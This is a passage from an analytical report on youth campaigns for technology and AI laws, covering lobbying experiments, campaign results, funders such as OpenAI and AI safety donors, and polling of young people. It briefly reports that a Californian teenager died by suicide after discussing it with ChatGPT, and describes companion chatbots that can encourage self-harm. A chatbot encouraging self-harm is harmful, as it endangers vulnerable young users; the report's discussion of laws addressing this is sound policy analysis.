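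In the second part of that experiment, a member of the legislature's own staff gave the same information to other members, who supported 26.7 per cent of the bills, about 10 points more than the control group. But by chance the staffer's briefings had covered two popular bills unusually often. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues put the gain at 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, which means the true effect could plausibly be anything from slightly negative to about 10 points. An earlier experiment with the same staffer found a gain of about 5 points, so the effect is probably real but smaller than the raw difference.

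If legislators trust staff more than advocates, a campaign may do better to persuade the staff. Committee staff raised the lack of outside audits in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, before Senator Scott Wiener agreed to add them. Camp and colleagues also point out that their lobbyists arrived late, when the wording of the bills was mostly settled. Lobbying may matter more while a bill is being drafted or amended in committee.

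Money affects who gets a meeting. For *Congressional Officials Grant Access to Individuals Because They Have Contributed to Campaigns*, Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted 191 House members to cosponsor a ban on a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO emailed each office to request a meeting with about a dozen CREDO supporters. All of the supporters had donated to political campaigns, but the emails described them at random as either "local campaign donors" or "local constituents".

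The member of Congress or chief of staff met 12.5 per cent of the groups that CREDO described as donors and 2.4 per cent of those it described as constituents. The chance of getting any meeting differed much less, at about 48 and 43 per cent. Kalla and Broockman measured access, not votes, so they could not say whether the donors got anything beyond a meeting with more senior people. Students on a lobby day are constituents at best, and few are known as donors, so they will probably meet junior staff.

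### Lobbying as free labour

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbyists usually aim to help these allies rather than change minds. A legislator cares about many issues but has a small staff and little time. Lobbyists supply allies with research, information about what other members want, and labor, so the allies can do more on issues they already care about.

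Suppose a senator's office can spare 100 hours for an AI bill that takes 300 hours to negotiate properly. If outside groups supply the other 200, the bill gets negotiated even though the senator's opinion of it has not changed.

The subsidy theory explains why groups without money or many members still get into legislators' offices, since they can offer expertise. It also fits Encode's work with Wiener, who wanted a frontier AI law before Encode sponsored one. It would explain why Camp and colleagues, who looked for changes in legislators' positions, found so little. A subsidy would instead affect which bills get written and how well they survive committee. Kroeger's finding that sponsored bills in California pass more often than similar unsponsored ones is consistent with this, though groups may also choose bills that are already likely to pass.

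But help matters less when others are offering it too. SB 53 had two other sponsors, who might have worked longer if Encode hadn't put in its 100 hours. The theory also doesn't cover everything. Voters' calls in Michigan probably worked by giving legislators information about their voters, which is a kind of persuasion.

### Size, unity and good behaviour

In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) tested how politicians react to protests. They took their hypotheses from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought protesters influence the powerful by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. In spring 2015 they visited 269 Belgian politicians, including ministers and party leaders, and showed each two invented television news reports of a demonstration for fairer treatment of asylum seekers.

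The reports came in 32 versions, which differed in the size of the crowd (about 500 or more than 5,000), whether the marchers all wanted the same thing or some had come about the war in Syria, whether they were calm or broke shop windows, and whether they had planned another protest. After each clip, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how much it interested them, how much they agreed, and how likely they were to act on it.

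Numbers and unity had the largest effects and affected all three ratings. Peaceful behaviour made politicians agree more, and signs of commitment made them think the issue more important. Their existing views on asylum still strongly influenced their answers. The ratings also record what politicians said they would do a minute after watching a clip, which is weak evidence of how they would vote.

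In *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests*, Leuschner (2024) gave 1,003 local politicians written scenarios that varied a protest's size, its peacefulness and how easily the politicians could act on its demand. The politicians were most responsive to peaceful protests. The two studies disagree about whether size or peacefulness matters most, perhaps because protests threaten local councillors and national ministers in different ways. Germany's school strikes in 2019 were large, peaceful and about one subject, so they had most of the features that were effective in either study.

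### People too young to vote

The Michigan experiment deliberately left children out. When a child answered the phone, the caller asked for an adult, and if nobody in the household was registered to vote, the call ended. The Alliance had also invited its members to get young people to email officials, but nobody recorded whether any did. The 12-point effect therefore comes from voters' calls. The experiment doesn't show whether a 16-year-old's call would have less effect, or more on a bill about schools.

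The closest test comes from North Carolina, where children only 8 to 10 years old learned about rubbish in the sea and then put on plays, art shows and a talent show, spoke at public meetings, or made short videos. *Youth Can Promote Marine Debris Concern and Policy Support Among Local Voters* (2021) surveyed 65 voters and 107 local officials who had seen the children's work. Both groups reported more concern than before and more support for a local ordinance. These increases were no larger among officials who knew the children than among those who did not.

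This study is weak evidence that children persuade officials. It had no comparison group, and officials answered the "before" and "after" questions in the same survey. The team had emailed 1,984 officials, so those who watched a video and replied were probably the interested ones. An adult who has just seen a nine-year-old's film about litter is also unlikely to report that it made no difference. Even so, liberals and conservatives stayed relatively far apart in their support for new rules, according to NC State's own release.

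Children's influence on their parents has better support. The North Carolina researchers cite an experiment in which children's lessons on climate change made their parents more worried about it, especially conservative parents. That fits the German polling after the school strikes, in which only voters who lived with children moved towards the Greens.

The Belgian experiment gives indirect evidence about protesters who cannot vote. The marchers in its news reports were mainly asylum seekers, and in half of the versions Belgian sympathisers marched with them. Adding the Belgians had no significant effect on politicians' reactions. Politicians may therefore take notice of a protest even when many of the protesters cannot vote, though adult asylum seekers are an imperfect stand-in for schoolchildren.

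### What would 17,000 messages buy?

Dickens, who wrote the review for the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people compare ways of doing good, used Bergan's experiments to estimate how many messages it takes to change the outcome of a legislative vote. The median estimate for Michigan was 17,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 6,200 to 130,000. The estimate for Congress was 2.2 million.

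A campaign's effect on a vote depends on how far one message moves a legislator, how many legislators there are, and how often a small shift in votes changes the result. Michigan has 148 legislators. Calling each of them 22 times would take 3,256 calls and, on the experiment's figures, raise support across the legislature by 12 points, or about 271 calls for each point.

The last part is the chance that a one-point shift turns a defeat into a win. Dickens estimated this from the margins of votes in Congress. A chance of about 1.6 per cent reproduces the published answer:

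(148 × 22) ÷ (12 × 0.016) ≈ 17,000 messages

Dickens cautiously assumed smaller effects than Bergan had found. If the effect were 6 points instead of 12, the chance would have to be about 3.2 per cent to give the same total.

The result assumes that each call has an equal effect. Bergan and Cole found no sign of that, since 22 calls worked as well as 65. If the first call has the whole effect, the same calculation gives about 770 messages, far below Dickens's interval. Their experiment is also compatible with a legislator needing 65 calls, in which case the calculation gives about 50,000.

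The figure of 17,000 is not a usable target. Spread over 148 legislators, it comes to 115 calls each, which by the same arithmetic would raise support by 63 points. Dickens warns against reading it as a target and treats it as a rate, so that 170 messages would give about a 1 per cent chance of changing the outcome.

The estimated cost for Michigan is $440,000, or about $26 a message, and depends heavily on the value Dickens puts on volunteers' time. Dickens assumes the volunteers are like the post's readers, who earn more than most people. Students' time would be valued lower, but legislators may also give their calls less weight.

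A bigger difficulty in applying the model to the campaigns in the preceding sections is that few of their votes were close. Maryland's vote was a unanimous win, so more messages could not have improved the outcome. KOSA stalled because House leaders would not schedule it for a vote, and the model does not account for persuading a Speaker.

### The campaigns side by side

The table grades the link between the young campaigners and the result. It does not grade the result itself.

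| Campaign | Demand | Main tactic | Result | Later fate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California design code | Safe settings and risk checks for children | Public advocacy | Passed unanimously, 2022 | Courts blocked the most far-reaching parts | Claimed |
| Maryland design code | The same, with a narrower duty | Testimony | Passed at the second attempt, 2024 | In force, with a lawsuit pending | Claimed |
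| Vermont design code | Safe settings and limits on harmful design | Testimony | Vetoed 2024, enacted 2025 | Due in January 2027, with a lawsuit pending | Claimed |
| For KOSA | A duty of care on platforms | Repeated visits to Congress | Passed the Senate, 2024 | House removed the duty in 2026 | Claimed |
| Against KOSA | No duty of care | Lobby day, letter and mass messages | Lost the Senate vote | House removed the duty in 2026 | Claimed |
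| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Removal of fake nudes | Victims' testimony | Law in 2025 | Removal duty in force, first convictions | Documented |
| German school strikes | Faster emissions cuts | Mass strikes | More votes for the Greens | Greens' gains among young voters faded | Measured, for votes only |
| German climate complaint | Fairer spread of emissions cuts | Lawsuit | Parliament set tougher targets, 2021 | 2045 target survives, measures weakened | Documented |
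| Green New Deal | Large public spending on clean energy | Sit-in, then a seat on a policy group | Large climate act, 2022 | Congress repealed much of it in 2025 | Claimed |
| SB 1047 | Safety duties on AI developers | Formal sponsorship | Passed, then vetoed, 2024 | Led to the governor's expert group | Documented, as sponsor |
| SB 53 | Published safety plans | Formal sponsorship | Law in 2025 | New York and Illinois passed similar laws | Documented, as sponsor |
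| Against a federal ban on state AI laws | Leave states free to legislate | Coalition | No ban by December 2026 | New bills pending | Claimed |

### Testimony and lobby days

Zamaan Qureshi gave much the same testimony in Vermont in the year the bill failed and the year it passed. Elliston Berry was also the young face of the TAKE IT DOWN Act both when it failed and when it passed. Because these tactics stayed the same, they cannot explain why the results changed.

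A witness's story mattered most when a legislator heard it before there was a bill, as with Berry's. Witnesses who testify on a finished text, like those at SB 53's last committee hearing, can influence much less.

Lobby days have a poor record. The ACLU's students reached the Capitol too late to change the Senate's vote on KOSA. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, more than half of the groups described as constituents got no meeting, even after an organiser followed up with the office. Visits seem to work for people who keep returning, as the bereaved parents did during the negotiations over the KIDS Act. Students with exams find it hard to visit that often, and Qureshi's colleagues, who also returned repeatedly, have no comparable recorded result.

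### Mass messages

Fight for the Future's mass messages against KOSA and Encode's early phone campaigns both disappointed their organisers, which is consistent with the 2017 survey's findings on prominent issues.

The experiments suggest that calls are more promising when they come from a few registered voters, concern an obscure bill, and go to state legislators who rarely hear from anyone. No youth campaign described here has publicly tested this. A student group could try this by asking parents and older siblings to call, though it would have to recruit them in the right districts.

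The clearest success for a petition was the one against exam-monitoring software at the University of Illinois, where no legislator was involved.

### Formal sponsorship and coalitions

Encode has formally sponsored two frontier AI bills in California. The legislature passed both, and the governor vetoed one. Sponsors get a place in the legislature's negotiations but have much less influence over the governor. Two bills are too few to give a success rate, though Kroeger's comparison of two decades of California bills also suggests that sponsored bills do better in the legislature. The evidence for sponsorship looks better than the evidence for other tactics partly because sponsorship leaves a public record in California. Encode may have done as much in New York, which keeps no public record of sponsoring groups.

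Sponsorship has a price, because the group must accept the compromises the author makes, as Encode did when SB 53 lost its audits.

Coalitions have been part of both wins and failures. They backed Maryland's code and opposed the federal ban on state AI laws, but one also backed the Youth AI Privacy Act, which has not got past a Senate committee. They are strongest when opposing legislation, as the fight over the federal ban showed. A small youth group adds little by signing a letter with 130 others, but it might add much more by organising the letter.

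### Strikes and elections

Strikes have the best evidence of any tactic but the least direct connection to a statute. Fabel and colleagues measured the effect of strikes on election results, while the strongest link between young Germans and a changed law came from a lawsuit.

A strike also has to be large to work, and none of the American technology campaigns described here has tried anything on the German scale. Sunrise's much smaller sit-in drew attention, but the movement's best-documented gain was a seat on Joe Biden's climate policy group, which it got when Democrats needed to reunite before an election.

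Elections can change more than any other tactic, but campaigners have the least control over them. After winning in 2024, Republicans undid much of the 2022 climate act, and the Democrats' win in the 2026 midterms has improved the prospects for strict state AI laws. Campaigners who take on an industry can also expose their allies to hostile spending, as happened to Alex Bores in his primary.

People under 18 can use these tactics only through other people. The German results suggest that parents are the most useful of them, at least where extra votes for a small party win it seats.

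### Why the wins look alike

Four of the wins came on a second attempt: the Maryland and Vermont codes, SB 53 and the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Each had a legislator determined to pass something. SB 53 and the TAKE IT DOWN Act were also narrower than SB 1047 and KOSA, which lost their most demanding provisions or never became law.

This clustering makes tactics hard to compare. Suppose students testify at 20 hearings, all for bills that leaders have already decided to pass, and skip 20 hearings on bills that are going to fail. Every bill with student testimony would pass, even though the testimony had no effect. This could easily happen unintentionally, because sponsors invite friendly witnesses and small groups with little money prefer bills that have a chance.

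Selection also biases comparisons of second attempts. A bill returns only if its sponsor still wants it, has kept a seat and thinks it can pass, so the comparison leaves out bills that nobody reintroduced. Reintroducing a bill is also not enough to pass it, since COPPA 2.0 and KOSA have both come back after failing and neither is law.

A failed first attempt can make a second one easier, as Sneha Revanur says of SB 1047 and as the rewriting of Maryland's code suggests. If so, some credit for the win belongs to people who worked on the failed bill, and a campaign that judges its tactics bill by bill will undervalue their work. But only legislators can be shown to have changed the texts, and young people's role in the first attempts is no better documented than their role in the second ones.

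A youth group could test some of this itself. The Michigan coalition randomised its calls within a campaign it was already running. A group that supports similar bills in several states could randomly assign legislators to hear from students, adult voters or neither, and then record their votes. It would have to pool results from several legislatures, because one is too small to reveal a modest difference, and publish them even if the adults did better.

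## Who funds and steers youth campaigns?

Foundations help fund both Encode and Design It For Us, and an adult-run group backed the campaign that Design It For Us grew out of. Such support can lead to co-optation, in which a funder, company, politician or larger organisation uses or redirects a campaign for its own ends. One possible sign is a change in a group's demands after the money or the partner arrives. Encode's demands changed, but the public record does not link the change to a donor. The clearest case of a partner altering a campaign's demands involved adults on both sides. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group, gave up a clause letting families sue AI companies when it joined OpenAI on a California ballot measure.

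### Foundation money

The Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund has supported both youth groups. Its first backers included Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, and Prince Harry and Meghan's Archewell Foundation. Eleven partners started the fund with $1.5 million, according to Omidyar Network's *First of its kind fund to power youth leadership in responsible technology* (2023). Its first grants totalled $2 million and went to 26 people and organisations, an average of about $77,000 each, according to the Archewell Foundation's *Youth Leaders Changing the Future of Technology*. By its third round, the fund put its total support at $7.5 million.

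The fund capped grants at $75,000 for new applicants and $150,000 for returning ones, according to a 2024 listing on fundsforNGOs. These are small sums for a lobbying group and might pay one or two people for a year. The fund counted leaders up to 30 as young, so founders could stay eligible for years after leaving college.

Design It For Us campaigned for California's design code in 2022, before the fund existed, and asked for much the same rules afterwards. Encode moved towards catastrophic risk while the fund was supporting it, but the fund had not chosen that subject. Hopelab, the non-profit that houses the fund, described Encode at its first grant as fighting for "human rights, accountability, and justice" in AI. The Susan Crown Exchange, another funder, used the same words when the fund renewed the grant.

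Pinterest is one of the fund's later donors. The fund has supported Encode, which says it takes no money from corporations. Pinterest also endorsed KOSA, which Design It For Us was campaigning for, but the young campaigners had endorsed the bill the year before.

Foundation money probably affects youth campaigns' tactics more than their demands. American private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying, so groups that depend on them have a reason to choose training and storytelling over asking legislators for votes. Applicants to the Youth Power Fund also needed charitable status or a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives a group's money and is responsible for how it is spent. This requirement gives adults some control over a youth group's budget even when they have no say over its aims.

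### Encode's AI safety donors

Critics are more suspicious of two other donors that Encode names, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The institute campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Most of the fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the institute and led an early round of investment in Anthropic.

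Critics charge that donors who fear human extinction turned a student group concerned with biased algorithms into a lobby for their own cause. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary raised a possible commercial motive, asking whether the backers of the company's critics "hold direct equity stakes in competitors", The Decoder, an AI news site, reported.

Tallinn has a stake in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Encode's rule excludes corporations, foreign governments and executives of top AI companies, but it does not mention investors. Tallinn's stake is a poor explanation for Encode's work, though, because SB 53 binds Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

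Sneha Revanur says ChatGPT changed her mind. Encode's home page lists its donors without amounts or dates, so readers cannot check whether the AI safety money came before or after that. Even knowing the order would not settle whether donors shaped the movement, because they can do so without changing anybody's mind, by choosing groups that already agree with them. Those groups can then hire staff, as Encode did when it stopped relying on volunteers, while students who still worry mainly about bail algorithms remain volunteers. On the available evidence, the donors may well have made Encode bigger, but nobody has shown that they told it what to ask for.

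### Accountable Tech and Design It For Us

Accountable Tech, an adult group, was involved in Design It For Us from the 2022 campaign onwards, so there are no earlier independent demands to compare with the later ones. It also employed a campaign manager for its youth work, Alison Rice. In *Tech accountability victories through kids safety*, Rice (2023) wrote that working with young leaders was most of the job.

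Rice's post is an interview with Zamaan Qureshi about a week of lobbying in Washington in July 2023. Six members of his group's core team met nearly a dozen members of Congress and, separately, White House staff. They also planted more than 100 signs on the Capitol lawn with the stories of young people from over 25 states. A Senate committee approved KOSA and COPPA 2.0 about a week later. Qureshi was confident that the group had "played a role", though KOSA already had 44 cosponsors. Neither Rice nor Qureshi said who paid for the trip.

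Qureshi offered some evidence of independence, saying that the coalition endorsed its three federal bills "democratically" and told legislators when it thought parts of a bill would harm young people. This sounds very different from the ACLU's student lobby day, where the adults had settled their position before the students arrived. But Qureshi did not describe the vote or name the parts that the coalition disliked. In April 2025 Accountable Tech was still publishing Qureshi's writing among its staff posts.

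The 2022 campaign best fits the rung of Hart's ladder for projects that adults start but whose decisions they share with young people, and the coalition may have moved up since. The most persuasive sign of that would be a public disagreement. If Design It For Us had ever opposed a bill that Accountable Tech supported, or the reverse, it would show that the young members could say no to their partner. Agreement is much harder to interpret, because groups usually partner with people who already think alike.

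### Standing beside a politician

Politicians also benefit from working with young people. The best-documented case is Senator Ted Cruz's work with Elliston Berry, whose case prompted the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Her demands did not change after Cruz got involved, though the act met only some of them.

Appearing with a politician can also help that politician advance causes the young person never endorsed. The event that launched the act associated Cruz with protecting teenagers from AI. Weeks after the act became law, he was leading the Senate's attempt to stop states from enforcing AI laws. Child-safety groups opposed the attempt.

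Campaigns get publicity from politicians. Encode's home page mentions its appearance at the signing of the Illinois AI law. Publicity like that can help a group raise money whether or not the group influenced the bill.

### How OpenAI took up children's safety

Some companies recruit teenagers directly. TikTok has a Youth Council, and in 2024 Snap chose 18 American teenagers for a Council for Digital Well-Being. Such panels can improve a product, but the company picks the members and decides what to publish about their advice. The panels don't necessarily affect its political positions either. Snap endorsed KOSA before it chose its council.

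OpenAI also lobbied in California against AB 1064, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reported. The bill would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations. Companion chatbots are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Common Sense Media sponsored the bill and Encode supported it, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*. The state legislature passed it in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October.

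Common Sense then proposed a broader version as a ballot measure. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) lists its main provisions, including independent safety audits and a right for private individuals to sue. OpenAI prepared a competing measure that, CalMatters reported, largely reflected existing law. Under both measures, whichever got more "yes" votes would win. OpenAI could therefore have blocked the stricter rules by getting more votes for its own measure, without arguing against child safety.

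On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense merged their measures. OpenAI planned to spend at least $10 million on the campaign, according to a news report republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The table compares Common Sense's original measure, the merged version and the bill that legislators were considering by the summer.

| | Common Sense's measure, October 2025 | Merged measure, January 2026 | SB 1119, text of June 2026 |
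|---|---|---|---|
| Families' right to sue | Yes | Dropped | Yes, if a child suffers actual harm |
| Independent audits | Yes | Yes, yearly | Yes, yearly |
| Ban on phones or connected devices in schools | Yes | Dropped | No |
| Children's data | No sales | No sharing without a parent's consent | No sale or sharing beyond what the bill allows |

This campaign's demands changed when OpenAI became its partner. Common Sense had a reasonable case for compromising, since doing so avoided a fight with a rich opponent and kept the audits. Its founder, Jim Steyer, told KQED that he would use whatever strategy got the rules passed. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said that Common Sense had credibility with parents and lawmakers and that trust mattered for OpenAI's "societal license" to operate.

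Unlike its former ally, Encode opposed the measure, and in March it joined more than two dozen organisations in asking OpenAI to abandon it. The privacy group EPIC, which also signed, objected that the protections were too narrow and that the measure would limit families' ability to sue (EPIC, 2026). Any later change would have needed a two-thirds vote of the legislature, LAist reported, so a weak rule could have been hard to strengthen.

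OpenAI and Common Sense halted the campaign, and legislators built on their framework in SB 1119, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, also sponsored it. Encode supported the bill but wanted it strengthened. The right to sue was restored, though the public record does not show who secured it.

On 28 August OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom to support the bill. O'Leary, who signed the letter, praised seven of the bill's requirements, including age checks, audits and limits on advertising, but did not mention lawsuits. She also thanked legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory". Under the June text, a chatbot would have deleted a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let it remember them. OpenAI's new product for teenagers relies on memory, so the company had a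 commercial reason to care about that clause.

Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September. It limits how long minors can use companion chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The legislature named the law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT.

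OpenAI changed its stance more than Encode did, going from opposing AB 1064 to supporting audits and parental alerts, while Encode backed both bills. OpenAI's money and its deal with Common Sense still influenced the framework legislators started from. Fairplay dismissed OpenAI's child safety proposals as "half-measures" and told the company to get out of the way of state legislation.

### The subpoenas

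OpenAI also put legal pressure on Encode, subpoenaing both the group and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy served Calvin's subpoena in August 2025, while legislators were still negotiating SB 53, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode had three full-time employees at the time, and Revanur was still at college, according to Goldman's 2025 Fortune article, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*.

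OpenAI subpoenaed Encode during its lawsuit with Elon Musk over OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional business. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI asked about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk, but also requested Calvin's communications about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had criticised the restructuring, received a similar subpoena.

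Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had taken Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind Encode. He added that subpoenas are routine in litigation. Calvin replied that Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the case to intimidate critics of its position on SB 53.

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the questions about Musk, since Encode had chosen to enter the case. It is less convincing for the SB 53 messages, because a list of donors would have answered OpenAI's question more directly, although OpenAI might say the messages could have revealed coordination with a rival. OpenAI's suspicions were sometimes far-fetched. It suspected that Musk was linked to another critic, whose chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The homeowners said they had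 named the company after the street, which used to be called that.

Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded. By then Newsom had signed SB 53. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas, which he said was "possibly a risk to my whole career". The pressure does not seem to have changed Encode's demands, but Calvin kept quiet about it until the bill was law because he did not want the bill's merits to be lost in a story about two organisations fighting.

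### Groups that look grassroots

O'Leary had demanded to know who was funding OpenAI's critics. In January 2026 she signed a state filing, OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), that named the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a committee "sponsored by OpenAI". The company's lawyers had formed the committee to promote the merged ballot measure, and OpenAI was its only funder.

OpenAI disclosed its role in a state filing, but not all the child-safety groups whose endorsements the coalition sought knew that it was involved. The coalition's emails in February called the initiative "sponsored by Common Sense" and named OpenAI only in the fine print, according to a blog post by the software company Mysterium VPN that summarised a San Francisco Standard investigation. The coalition's homepage did not mention OpenAI when it launched in March. Wilkins reported in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed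 to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that at least two organisations withdrew after learning who was behind the coalition.

The coalition presented itself as a movement of parents and advocates, and it was not a youth group. There is little evidence of companies paying young influencers to speak about these bills, partly because federal lobbying reports do not cover appeals to the public and federal election rules do not require influencers to disclose payments from political groups.

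According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, OpenAI says it has no affiliation with Leading the Future, the political fund that opposed Alex Bores, or with its offshoot Build American AI, and has given them no money. OpenAI's president did give to the fund, as an individual.

### What an outsider would need to see

The Hewlett Foundation's public record of one of its grants to the Youth Power Fund, *Hopelab* (2023), lists the sum ($200,000), the date (9 June 2023), the term (12 months) and the purpose. If Encode published those four facts for every large grant, anyone could compare them with the dates when its aims changed. Foundations' tax returns already contain some of this information, but they appear late and may name a fiscal sponsor instead of the youth group that spends the money.

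Design It For Us could publish the votes behind its endorsements, the ages of those who voted, and the work Accountable Tech's staff did for it. A company with a teen council could publish the members' advice beside its response, which would also meet Hart's standard for consultation. A coalition asking for endorsements could name its main funder in the first line of its email.

The strongest argument against publishing donors' names is that opponents can use them. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the civil rights organisation NAACP to hand over its membership list, because members had faced threats and lost jobs when people learned their names. Encode's experience with OpenAI shows why a small group might still be wary. But this argument applies mainly to individuals, and much less to foundations that already report their grants. A campaign could keep small donors private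 and name anyone who gives more than, for example, 5 per cent of its budget.

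## Whom do youth campaigners speak for?

Even a campaign free of its funders' influence may speak for very few young people. Campaigners who claim to speak for young people may mean that their group resembles young people, shares their opinions, or has their authorisation. A group can meet one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a perfect cross-section of teenagers has no authority to speak for others if nobody chose it, whereas a student council elected by the whole school does, even if all its members come from rich families.

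Climate strikers in Europe were more often female than other young people, and more often came from educated homes. Nobody seems to have published similar data on the members of technology campaigns. Polls show that teenagers disagree about banning under-16s from social media, and that support is lowest among those the ban would affect. Australia passed such a ban in 2024 over the objections of many organisations that work with young people.

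### Who joins

In *Protest for a future*, Wahlström, Kocyba and colleagues surveyed crowds in 13 European cities at the first global climate strike in March 2019. Interviewers handed out flyers linking to an online questionnaire. Because interviewers tend to approach people who look friendly, a colleague counted rows of marchers and pointed out who should get the next flyer. The team approached more than 10,000 people and received 1,905 responses.

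Of the school students who answered, 66.4 per cent were female and 71.3 per cent had at least one parent with a university degree. Only about a third of adults in the European Union had a degree at the time. The share of teenagers with at least one graduate parent was higher, which narrows the gap, but the researchers still concluded that educated families were over-represented. The strikes also attracted newcomers, with about 38 per cent of the school students demonstrating for the first time, compared with an average of 10 per cent in earlier protest surveys.

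Many of the strikers were not young. The median age in March was 21, and half of those who answered in Brussels were over 40. That September the organisers explicitly invited adults. De Moor, Uba and colleagues repeated the survey in 19 cities around the world for *Protest for a future II* and received 3,154 responses. The median age had risen to 28, and only 31 per cent were 19 or younger. Women made up 59 per cent of the crowd and over 70 per cent of its teenagers. In Stockholm, Sydney, Brussels and New York, almost half were 46 or older, although the New York figure comes from only 97 responses.

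Fewer than one in five of the people approached in March filled in the questionnaire, and the most committed strikers were probably the most likely to respond. The researchers tried to check for this bias by interviewing every fifth person on the spot, and de Moor and colleagues expected any correction to be very small. Neither survey shows much about younger children, because the teams generally did not question those under 14 or 15.

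In New York, Kessler and Pizmony-Levy surveyed 203 people at a strike in September 2021. Their average age was 16, 70 per cent were women and 49 per cent were people of colour. The crowd was more diverse than those at most protests, but about 85 per cent of pupils in the city's public schools are not white.

No comparable survey of the members of Encode, Design It For Us or the Young People's Alliance seems to exist. The digital rights group EFF (2024) reported that Encode had more than 1,000 students in over 40 states and 30 countries. Those figures show how widely the network had spread, but not who belonged to it. Sneha Revanur told 80,000 Hours that she had "all the hallmarks of a Bay Area teenage striver", and Zamaan Qureshi studied at a private university in Washington, but two leaders' backgrounds are poor evidence about the whole membership. Still, unpaid work and repeated trips to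 a capital probably favour students with time and money to spare.

### What young people think of limits on social media

The British government plans to keep under-16s off the main social media platforms from spring 2027. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) describes a July poll of 2,087 people aged 13 to 18 by the polling firm Survation. Overall, 46 per cent thought the government was right to restrict under-16s' social media use and 44 per cent thought it was wrong. Among those aged 13 to 15, who could lose access, 39 per cent thought it was right and 50 per cent wrong. Among those aged 16 to 18, who are old enough to keep it, 52 per cent thought it was right and 36 per cent wrong.

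*Violence and social media* (2026), a Youth Endowment Fund survey of nearly 10,000 people aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales, found that 88 per cent wanted some minimum age for social media. Only 33 per cent put that age at 16 or later, as the government has, while 51 per cent chose an age between 10 and 15. Campaigners for the government's limit and their opponents could therefore both cite the survey truthfully.

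Survey answers also depend on whether the question is about one person's account or everyone's. In a 2023 experiment, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would want for giving up TikTok for four weeks. If other students kept using it, they wanted $59 on average. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university leave, including themselves. Many teenagers may therefore dislike losing their own account and still prefer that nobody their age had one, which a poll would miss if it included only one of these questions.

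*Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (Gottfried and Anderson, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 9,750 US adults. Among those aged 18 to 29, 52 per cent supported a ban and 26 per cent opposed it. Two-thirds of this age group also wanted platforms to verify users' ages, compared with 78 per cent of all adults. The survey did not include teenagers, who may well be less keen. In 2023, Pew found that 81 per cent of adults but only 46 per cent of teenagers favoured requiring parents' consent for a minor's account.

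The table shows these results alongside the campaigns' positions. Its last row uses the Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026), a student-run survey that included 2,008 registered voters aged 18 to 34.

| Issue | Campaigners' position | Polls |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | Design It For Us backed KOSA, which would let minors turn them off | 46 per cent of UK teenagers want companies to limit or remove them, and 21 per cent disagree |
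| Ban for under-16s | The American campaigns mostly sought safer design instead | UK teenagers split 46 to 44 in favour of restrictions, and Americans aged 18 to 29 favour a ban 52 to 26 |
| Age checks | Qureshi stressed that Vermont's 2024 bill did not require them | 66 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 support them |
| Advanced AI | Encode works mainly on catastrophic risk | Voters aged 18 to 34 stress superintelligence less than voters overall |

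The campaigns match young people's opinions most closely on design limits, where supporters outnumber opponents two to one and many have no firm view. Young people have no single opinion on bans and age checks, so the split between young campaigners over KOSA is unsurprising.

Encode has the weakest claim to share young people's priorities. When the Yale Youth Poll showed voters of all ages pairs of issues and asked which mattered more to their vote, they chose the cost of living 84 per cent of the time and AI 24 per cent. On AI, young and older voters both worried most about misinformation and people losing the habit of thinking for themselves, but young voters cared far more about its effect on the environment. Young voters may still want laws on catastrophic risk without ranking them highly, and Encode could reasonably answer that an advocate's job is to notice dangers before most people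 do. But that argument rests on expertise, and would apply equally to a group run by older people.

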